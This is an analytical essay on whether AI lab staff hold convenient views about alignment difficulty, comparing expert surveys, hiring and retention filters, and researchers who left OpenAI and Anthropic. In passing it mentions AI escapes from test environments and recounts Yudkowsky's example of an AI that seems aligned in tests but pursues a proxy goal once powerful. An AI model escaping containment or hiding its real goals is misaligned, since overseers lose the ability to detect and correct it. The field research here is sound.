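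Neither this difference nor any other difference on a single statement was statistically significant. With groups this small, a moderate effect of working at a lab could easily have gone unnoticed, so the lack of significance is close to uninformative. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a comparison of 25 people with 25 others on a yes-or-no question needs a gap of about 40 percentage points, such as 30% against 70%. Testing 50 statements at once, as Schuett and colleagues did, requires an even larger gap.

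Lab staff liked having other labs and outside researchers look at their models, but were less keen on pausing work or telling the government. That is roughly what we would expect if people resist the rules that would restrict their employer most. But lab staff were also more willing than others (0.9 against 0.4) to say that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, which would restrict their employers too. And anyone who searches 50 statements for a pattern after seeing the answers will find one. I would treat their weaker support for pausing as something for a bigger survey to test.

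This survey had no question about how hard respondents thought alignment was. Lab staff may have been less supportive of pausing because they thought the problem more manageable, because they had more to lose, or because they knew more about what a pause would involve. The statements concerned what labs should do, and only a few involved governments, so the survey provides little evidence about support for binding laws.

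### The larger surveys since then

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is probably the best current source of expert forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs the panel, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that early results showed no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

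That comparison is by profession, and it concerns forecasts of AI progress and its effects more than views on alignment. Leaders of frontier labs did stand out, expecting significantly more progress than the median expert. They have an interest in predicting rapid progress because such predictions attract investors, but people who expect rapid progress are also the most likely to found such a company. The experts were answering a survey while the executives were speaking publicly, so the gap could also reflect a difference between what people say in private and in public.

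Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to a LEAP question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute separately corrected its report of the answers. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030, but the report had presented this as each scenario's probability.

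In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's post gives a single median for all experts and does not compare employers.

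The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a forecast of what governments will do, so it does not show what the experts advocate. An expert who wants a ban but expects governments to reject it would give a low figure, and so would one who opposes restrictions and expects governments to agree.

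*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared people who work at AI companies with academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the official forecasts. If working at an AI company had a strong general effect on how people see the technology, the groups' answers might have differed. But employees may be sober about economic growth and still hold convenient views about whether their own company is dangerous.

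The biggest surveys cover published AI researchers in general. AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016, got 2,778 responses in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted research on reducing the risks to get more priority.

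AI Impacts made a rough comparison of researchers by employer in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the median researcher in industry and the median researcher in academia each put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Industry researchers as a group therefore don't think the risk is negligible. The two groups may still disagree, since one median could be 5% and the other 10%.

The next round reached 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in 2024, before the escapes from test environments and the labs' calls for a slowdown.

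O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran an even larger survey, whose main strength is its size, with more than 4,000 respondents. As AI Impacts points out, only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey, and the researchers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is criticising a rival, but a 4% response rate is still a serious weakness. Even a clear difference between industry and academia in such a survey could come from who chose to reply.

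In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that result is representative, opinion has moved a long way since 2023. But an overall majority can't show whether lab staff share that view.

In a much smaller survey, 59 leading figures in AI safety answered questions in February 2026 before a private meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. That range is far wider than any gap between employers in the surveys above, except the gap between MIRI and the others. A breakdown by employer would therefore have been useful, but the organisers did not publish one.

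Individual lab employees have also given high figures in public. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger, at Anthropic, gives a similar estimate. Worried employees have more reason to talk to reporters, so these estimates are not a representative sample of lab staff. But they count against any version of the position explanation in which a lab salary stops people from believing, or saying, that AI could kill everyone.

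### Why the missing gap proves little

The lack of a clear gap is some evidence that lab jobs don't have a large, simple effect on risk estimates. This evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of respondents, mainly because of who falls into each category.

Most people in the AI industry do not work at frontier labs. A published industry researcher may work for a chip designer, a bank or a medical software start-up, and have no particular reason to defend OpenAI. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten industry respondents works at a frontier lab, and that the job lowers their estimates by ten percentage points. The industry average would then fall by one point, too little for a survey to detect. Surveys that recruit through academic publications probably also miss many lab employees who no longer publish.

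Even studies that recruit from a range of employers can define expertise loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. Two years at an AI research lab, a government agency or a safety organisation was enough to qualify. Some participants nominated themselves through an open form, and some were found through other participants. This is a sensible way to collect a variety of opinions but a poor way to measure how opinions differ between employers, because enthusiasts nominate themselves and their friends.

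A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. The organisers gave the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer among AI researchers had been 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member chose the 40–60% range before the event began. People who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, though some of the difference may have come from a change in the wording, the use of ranges or the two years between the surveys.

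A survey can limit this problem. AI Impacts paid its respondents, and its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so a high response rate among the most worried researchers cannot explain that figure.

Self-selection distorts a comparison of employers most when it differs between groups. If worried people are twice as likely to reply in every group, the survey will overstate average worry but will usually still show which group is more worried. If worried academics reply but worried lab employees don't, for fear of being recognised, the survey will show a gap that doesn't exist. Unhappy lab employees may instead be especially keen to reply because the form is anonymous, which would bias the comparison the other way.

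The February 2026 survey has a related problem, because the organisers chose whom to invite, and a sample that leaves out the people who disagree most will make employers look more alike than they are. One critic said that the group leaned heavily towards one cluster of opinion within AI safety, and that attendees could read memos arguing for some of the priorities they later voted on. The organisers accepted the first point but thought the second had less effect than he believed. Another commenter thought such a survey should distinguish several groups, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and people with Anthropic's outlook.

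### Asking about doom when the question is alignment

Even with a perfect sample, most of these questions measure something other than alignment difficulty. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. So two people who agree about alignment could give 2% and 10% because one expects AI to improve faster. If lab staff expect faster progress than outsiders but think alignment is easier, the two effects might cancel out, and the survey would show both groups giving the same estimates.

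Comments on Bensinger's survey show that a single answer can combine several separate worries. One respondent gave 26% for the first question and 66% for the second, and listed three reasons for the gap: developers might apply a good solution badly or not at all, aligned systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, and alignment might be impossible. Only the last is plainly a claim about how hard alignment is. Another answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that technical safety research is necessary but only a small part of what has to go right.

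The question in the February 2026 survey did not mention AI. One respondent's estimate came mostly from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. These two could agree completely with other respondents about alignment and still give estimates at the opposite end of the range.

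In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field set out to measure how convincing experts find particular "threat models", accounts of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Such ratings are more useful here than P(doom), slang for a person's probability of catastrophe. Someone who doubts that AI systems will develop aims of their own and someone who expects governments to step in may both say 5%, but only the first thinks alignment is manageable.

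A fair test of the two explanations needs surveys that ask the same people about both beliefs and policies, and few do. Schuett and colleagues collected policy views but not beliefs, and LEAP's wave on major risks did the opposite. AI Impacts covered both in 2023, but it showed most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, so fewer people answered any given pair. Its policy questions were also very general, such as whether to favour more safety research, which almost anyone can support whether they want a transparency law or a ban.

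The February 2026 survey comes closest, since it asked respondents both what they believed and where the field should put its effort. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This link between belief and priority, among people in much the same line of work, fits the difficulty explanation's general idea that beliefs drive what people ask for, though the belief was about timing rather than how hard alignment is.

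When respondents chose up to three areas that most needed more resources, technical safety research came tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy were near the top. Respondents may think alignment is too hard for research alone to solve, or that research already has plenty of money. The organisers did not include a pause as an option, and one respondent wrote that it should have been its own category, with much more money.

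### A survey that could tell

A useful survey would need enough people from the frontier labs. By the same statistical standard as before, detecting a gap as large as 30% versus 60% takes about 42 people in each group, and detecting 40% versus 50% takes about 390 in each. Comparing people who hold the same belief takes more respondents. If only a fifth of lab staff think alignment is very hard, 200 replies from labs would include about 40 who think so, which is enough to find a large difference between them and outsiders who share that belief, but not a small one.

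Researchers should choose these employees at random and record who refuses to take part. They should also record each employee's role and seniority, and whether they hold shares, since a safety researcher, a salesperson and a founder may have little in common apart from their employer. The outsiders should include academics, government advisers, grantees and campaigners as separate groups, because combining them would hide any influence of having a campaign job.

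Researchers should ask about alignment with everything else held fixed. They could ask, "Suppose that the most careful lab builds an AI far more capable than people within ten years. How likely is it that this system will reliably do what its developers intend?" They should leave to separate questions how soon such a system will exist, whether other labs would be as careful and whether someone would misuse it. They should also ask lab staff whether their own employer makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

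On policy, everyone should judge the same specific measures: a duty to publish safety tests, a government power to block a release, a compulsory pause after a failed test, an internationally verified slowdown, and a ban on superintelligence. They should say which measures they want and which they think advocates should ask for, since the two may differ for tactical reasons.

Some employees will not trust a promise of anonymity. Researchers who study sensitive opinions often address this with a list experiment. One randomly chosen group of lab staff sees four uncontroversial policies and says only how many they support. A second random group sees the same four plus a ban on superintelligence. If the first group supports 2.1 policies on average and the second 2.5, about 40% of lab staff support the ban, although no individual has revealed their answer. Asking a third random group directly would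 show how many are willing to admit supporting the ban. The method needs several hundred people to give a reasonably precise figure, so it would work better across all the labs together than within one.

A lab that surveyed its own staff would have an interest in the result, and so would a group that campaigns for a ban. The two could agree on the questions, write down what each expects to find, and then have a university run the survey. Respondents should also say when they took their job and what they thought about alignment before then, to help distinguish those who already held their views from those whose views changed on the job.

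## Who joins which organisation, and with what views

Dario Amodei left an unusually good record of his views from before he had a stake in an AI company. He argued about AI risk with MIRI's leaders more than seven years before he co-founded Anthropic.

### What Amodei and Yudkowsky said in 2013

Five people met on 27 October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, shared many of his doubts about MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, defended the institute. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the full 62-page transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the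 transcript, so it is a better guide to people's arguments than to their exact words.

The subject was "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for very powerful AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky's main worry was that good behaviour in tests would not last once an AI became far more intelligent. He imagined an AI whose goal seems to be making people happy but is really making them smile. As long as pleasing people is its only way to get smiles, nobody can tell the difference. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces instead. The programmers misunderstood what the AI was doing, even though it understood happiness perfectly well.

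Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei argued that an AI that can make people smile needs a detailed understanding of people, and that it would be strange for its programmers to have given it such a crude goal. He also suggested that safety and competence might go together, so many dangerous designs would break down before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can work without being safe, even though a safe AI has to work.

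They eventually traced much of their disagreement to transparency, or how well people can see what is happening inside an AI. Amodei called this the "linchpin". Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. But he expected developers to get their systems working before trying to understand them, if they tried at all. Amodei thought the field had already improved and did not have a huge distance left to go.

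These positions predict fairly well what the two men did next. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which builds neural networks and invests heavily in studying how they work internally. Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Amodei neither had an AI company nor owned shares in one in 2013, so Anthropic cannot have caused his original disagreement with Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's statements are less useful as evidence, because he already worked for MIRI and had helped build its reputation. Applying the same test to him would require statements he made before MIRI's founding in 2000.

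The conversation is a poor predictor of what Yudkowsky and Amodei later asked of governments. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. He doubted that politicians could understand the problem, and MIRI planned to do the research itself. Yet Yudkowsky later argued for a worldwide ban, which requires far more from politicians than the transparency laws Amodei was still recommending in January 2026. Both men's political demands changed a great deal, while their disagreement about the technology stayed recognisably the same.

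It is also unclear how much the group disagreed about difficulty. Steinhardt's impression was that they "roughly agree about the difficulty" and differed over sociological matters, such as whether academics could help. Karnofsky called Friendly AI "incredibly hard" and put the odds of achieving it without better AI tools at basically zero. He wanted to wait for those tools, while Yudkowsky feared there would be no time left to use them once they existed. Two people can therefore both call alignment extremely hard and still disagree about whether building more advanced AI makes it easier. Karnofsky's view gives people a reason to work with a frontier lab that Yudkowsky's does not.

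Early views also did not determine where people would work. Steinhardt agreed with Amodei on most technical points but later ran a university research group.

### Warnings from before the company existed

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the 2013 conversation in response to people who think AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Alexander writes that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This overstates Amodei's warnings in 2013. Amodei agreed that keeping a general AI within safe limits would be much harder than building a Mars rover, and he called some designs dangerous. But he spent most of the meeting arguing that MIRI exaggerated particular dangers, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

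Alexander's evidence from 2017 is stronger. Amodei by then worked on safety at OpenAI, in a team of two. He said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that labs form a coalition, which might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

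Amodei's call in 2026 for labs to slow down together closely resembles that proposal, so he did not invent it to help sell Anthropic's shares. However, a fear of arms races is different from a belief about how hard alignment is, since a person could fear them and still think that any careful lab would solve alignment easily given enough time. We also can't tell from these statements whether Amodei would ask for something stricter today if he had never started a company.

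### Who founded Anthropic, and who followed

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Former employees told Nolan that, besides being concerned about safety, the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Many early recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks.

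Anthropic was most likely to attract researchers who thought that the danger from AI was serious and that careful developers could reduce it. Researchers who saw no serious danger had little reason to leave a successful lab over safety, and those who thought nobody could align advanced AI with current methods had little reason to start another lab using them. Anthropic's first employees may therefore have seen alignment as manageable before they joined.

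Selection and self-interest are hard to separate for the founders because they created their own positions. Someone who wants to build powerful AI may find it easy to believe that a careful builder would make the world safer. The 2013 transcript shows that Amodei was relatively optimistic before the company existed, but not why. His shares have since given him a financial reason to keep that view.

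The founding is also an increasingly weak guide to current staff. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom joined a famous and valuable company rather than a small group of worried researchers. Nolan reports that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Researchers who found optimism in a survey of today's employees could not assume that all of them were chosen in the way the first ones were.

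### How MIRI gathered pessimists

MIRI's research appealed to people with a different set of beliefs. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start, and doubted that anyone could make a powerful system safe later if it had been built without that concern. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research towards a "more formal understanding" of AI systems smarter than people. Someone who expected ordinary machine learning and plenty of testing to be enough would have seen little point in this work.

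The way MIRI judged talent may have strengthened the effect. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that people invented schemes for Friendly AI without asking how they could fail. Steinhardt told him that he seemed to judge others' ability by whether they agreed with things he found obvious. Yudkowsky accepted that it could look that way to others, but said it didn't look that way to him.

Yudkowsky then gave an explanation that partly supports Steinhardt. He said he had rejected his own early ideas mainly because he already believed the problem was immensely hard, so he assumed they must be wrong. If so, a test of whether candidates attack their own proposals will tend to favour those who already think alignment is very hard. An organisation that used such a test only to look for skill could still end up with a staff of pessimists.

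Influence could have worked alongside selection. Yudkowsky thought that Benja Fallenstein, who had spent weeks on these problems, might acquire the critical skills he was looking for. A new researcher who spends months finding flaws in every proposal may become more pessimistic, either because the proposals are bad or because colleagues reward finding flaws. The very high estimates from MIRI's staff in the 2021 survey fit both selection and influence, and the record from 2013 shows how each could have operated.

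### The arguments for and against joining a lab

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, calls working at a frontier AI company an important option whose impact is hard to assess (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). It says some roles could do a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that they also bring good pay, prestige and experience that is useful elsewhere. Among the drawbacks, it lists financial and social incentives and the chance that an employee may speed up the development of systems that could cause extreme harm.

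Critics think this is far too favourable. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change the odds much. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the researcher from sharing any insights outside the company. The leading labs put most of their resources into making models more capable.

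In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that labs can use their safety teams to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. He complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board, which promised to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, included IT support and product roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged.

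Someone replying to Ellen gave several reasons for having worried people inside the labs. They learn what the labs are doing and can use that knowledge later in their careers. Other researchers may take safety more seriously if they have lunch with someone who is worried about it. If a lab behaves recklessly, only its employees can blow the whistle. The balance of power inside a company can also change. Ellen agreed that whistleblowing was the crux. He had some hope that employees' presence was good overall if they did blow the whistle, but if they only talked to colleagues, he didn't see when they would ever resist.

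Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Adding a good researcher to a lab is valuable if the lab's methods can work with enough effort, but otherwise does little except help the lab. Some objections would apply even if alignment were easy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, made one in a passage that Ellen quotes. He objected that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders, and that without such trust the company was just another competitor in an arms race. A person could turn down a job at Anthropic for that reason and still be quite optimistic about the technical problem.

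### How small filters add up

Who becomes a long-serving lab employee depends on who applies, whom the lab hires and who chooses to stay. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical people who want to work on AI safety. Half of them think alignment is tractable, meaning that current approaches could solve it.

| Invented numbers | Think alignment tractable | Think it very hard | Share who think it very hard |
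|---|---|---|---|
| Want to work on AI safety | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Apply to a lab | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Get a job there | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Still there three years later | 48 | 6 | 11% |

In this example, people who think alignment is tractable are three times as likely to apply, a third more likely to get the job if they apply, and twice as likely to stay. They are therefore eight times as likely to become long-serving lab employees (3 × 4/3 × 2 = 8), even though nobody has changed their mind. People outside the lab remain almost evenly split, with 52% thinking alignment is very hard. The lab's filters alone would not produce a group as pessimistic as MIRI, so MIRI must have had filters of its own.

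There is some evidence that each filter exists, but not of how strong it is. The arguments above give pessimists more reason not to apply. As for hiring, 80,000 Hours said in an earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, that some roles suit people who are comfortable with "quick and morally ambiguous decision making". An applicant who thinks the labs' work may kill everyone is less likely to fit that description. Labs also naturally prefer candidates who believe in the research they would be doing.

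*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. But people leave for better offers or because of disputes with managers as well as out of worry, so the number of departures is not enough to tell how much the mix of beliefs changed.

Some selection effects instead favour people who are worried about AI. People who see no danger rarely apply for safety jobs, and some who are very worried join a lab to watch it or to influence colleagues. This may help explain why labs employ people like Evan Hubinger who give high estimates of the risk. Sorting probably excludes people who think the labs' whole approach is hopeless more than it excludes people who only think the danger is great.

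Sorting can also happen before anyone applies to a lab. Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that most of the field's money and people support a strategy of getting AI systems to help solve alignment. A strong camp thinks this can never work, because any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement in 2013. Newcomers who side with Yudkowsky will find fewer mentors and jobs, at non-profits as well as at labs, and may leave the field or turn to campaigning. By 2025, one list of organisations had recorded MIRI's technical research as closed and moved the institute to the advocacy category.

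### Where safety researchers work

That list comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counted the equivalent of 604 people working full-time on technical safety research. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which together made up 15% of the total. The largest employer was the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. About 500 more people worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs, only 20 of them at labs.

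McAleese estimated each figure from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the result an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how low the lab figures were. McAleese agreed the lab figures might be too low, partly because they leave out staff who work on safety only some of the time.

A later count found far more people at the labs. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their staff, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. That included around 200 at OpenAI, compared with 25 in McAleese's two lists. OpenAI may have hired more people in the meantime, but so large a gap suggests that the two counts covered different kinds of work. For instance, preventing a chatbot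 from giving harmful medical advice is safety work, but it has little to do with controlling superintelligence.

The size of the whole field is just as uncertain. Kidd puts it at 2,000–4,000 full-time workers, two to four times McAleese's figure.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. MATS reports a similar percentage for its own alumni and says that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The study of nine fellowships covered only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and its author describes the findings as directional. People who left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship, which would make the study's 80% too high. Fellowships could provide much better evidence on selection if they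 asked applicants how hard they thought alignment was and then recorded where they went to work.

Habryka estimated in 2026 that more than half of the "talent-weighted" people in AI safety work at frontier labs. This can be true despite the apparent conflict with all these figures, because he gave more weight to better researchers. If labs employ L people and everyone else employs O, the labs have more than half of the talent when the average lab researcher counts for more than O/L times as much as the average outsider. The table gives this threshold for three combinations of L and O.

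| Counts used | At labs | Elsewhere | Share at labs | Weight needed for half the talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical staff only | 90 | 514 | 15% | 5.7 |
| Olson for labs, McAleese for everyone else | 373 | 994 | 27% | 2.7 |
| Olson for labs, Kidd for the whole field | 373 | 1,627–3,627 | 9–19% | 4.4–9.7 |

A weight of 2.7 is easy to believe, because labs pay more than non-profits, can choose among many applicants and give researchers access to the newest models, while many people elsewhere are recent trainees. A weight of nearly ten is much harder to believe. Nobody has measured talent in this way, and any measure would depend on which research seems valuable. Someone who thinks the labs' methods can't work would give less weight to people who are good at them.

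Habryka used his estimate of where the talent is to argue that the labs' incentives shape how hard the whole field thinks alignment is. If the estimate is right, the labs have the means to do this. But if the labs had hired the most talented people who already thought alignment was tractable, they would have the same concentration of talent and much the same opinions.

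## Whether views change when people change jobs

Following one person through a job change avoids part of this problem. The person brings the same abilities, temperament and earlier opinions to both jobs, so a change of view soon after the move is harder to attribute to selection. This comparison requires two dated statements on the same question, one from before the move and one from after.

Five well-known moves into and out of frontier labs come close to showing whether views change when people change jobs, but none has comparable statements from before and after the move about how hard alignment is. The recorded changes of mind are mostly about the person's employer.

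### Kokotajlo and Ngo leave OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose hopes rose after the July 2026 statement, worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He already expected rapid progress when he arrived. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story in which AI advances quickly. In November 2023, while still at OpenAI, he argued in a published debate that AGI was probably only a few years away. Two months after resigning, he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

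His job doesn't seem to have calmed him down. His estimate may have risen at some point, but the 2021 story gave no probability to compare with the 70%. He said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it got close to AGI, though, and someone who thought alignment was fairly easy could have lost that confidence too.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take the shares after journalists reported it, so he lost far less than he had expected. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

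His first public demands were mild for someone with such a high estimate. In October 2024 he co-wrote an article asking for more transparency from the labs and protection for whistleblowers. By then he had no lab to please, so the most natural explanation is that he was being tactical. He may have thought that governments would accept little else, or that people needed to see what the labs were doing before they would support anything stronger.

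Richard Ngo published *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a detailed case for taking the risk seriously, in 2020. He was working at OpenAI when he debated alignment difficulty with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, and was clearly the more optimistic of the two. He left in November 2024, after about three years of governance work there, and wrote in his resignation message that he found it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Like Kokotajlo, he cited concerns about the company and his own usefulness there, and he gave no new estimate of how hard alignment is.

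### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He considered Anthropic more cautious, according to CTV News. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's explanation for leaving. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, that agreements between American labs to slow down had become more realistic, and that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he said that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed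 up recursive self-improvement.

The evidence for what Coxon believed before 2026 is his own recollection. He told Booth that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it took time to "fully internalize emotionally" the chance that everything goes wrong. It sounds as though he had known the argument for years and it slowly came to affect him emotionally. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, and he pointed to AI's recent results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face rather than to any single breakthrough. Any change in his beliefs therefore happened while he worked at the labs and led to his departure, whereas the position explanation predicts that the new job comes first and the new belief follows.

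Many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him about the danger. He discussed his decision with them before leaving, and said they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, believing that the race would happen anyway and they might as well make their part of it as safe as possible. Two of them publicly confirmed their agreement about the danger within a day or so. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger called Coxon correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

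Coxon and Hubinger seem to hold similar beliefs and differ mainly in how they acted on them. Coxon didn't need to resign to ask for a slower pace. More than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs had signed the July statement, which called for tools to slow development, and most presumably kept their jobs. Coxon went further than the statement by accusing both of his employers of behaving irresponsibly and suggesting a temporary ban.

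Coxon's finances fit the position explanation badly. He left Anthropic before working there for six months, when employees' first shares vest, so he gave up all of his. According to Axios, he still owned shares in OpenAI. But he criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, saying that many more people there were just in it for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. A shareholder protecting his money would have attacked only Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A ban on better models would probably also lower the value of his OpenAI shares.

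He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because companies in a race end up cutting corners. His case against Anthropic was therefore largely a prediction, and his four months of inside knowledge support it less than the publicity suggested.

Few departures are this costly. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years, so their shares had presumably vested. Joe Benton and Josh Engels moved from Anthropic and Google to independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Someone who leaves a lab after several years gives up future pay but usually keeps what they have earned, and may be rich enough not to need the salary.

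### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh gives the most direct testimony that a lab job affected someone's thinking. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

After leaving his lab, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that his doubts had grown much stronger since he left, and that while he was at the lab he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of [his] own motivated reasoning".

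In his account, Anthropic justifies building the most capable models largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead the race. Employees who start to think better of OpenAI therefore lose some of the justification for their own work and have to consider that they may have made the world more dangerous. That thought, he said, is especially painful for people who took the job to do good. They can avoid it by continuing to think badly of OpenAI, and their colleagues won't correct them because they have the same reason to think badly of it.

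This is close to what Akerlof and Dickens's theory of convenient beliefs suggests for people who join a lab out of worry. Zarkesh persuaded himself that other companies were much less trustworthy than his own, not that AI was safe. Coxon had noticed something similar after only four months, and told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh wrote later and may have read that interview, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

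A survey that asked only for a probability of catastrophe would probably have missed his change of mind, because the letter is mainly about Anthropic's effect on the world and its rivals' intentions, with little on how hard alignment is. His estimate might even have fallen, because he came to think cooperation between the labs was more realistic.

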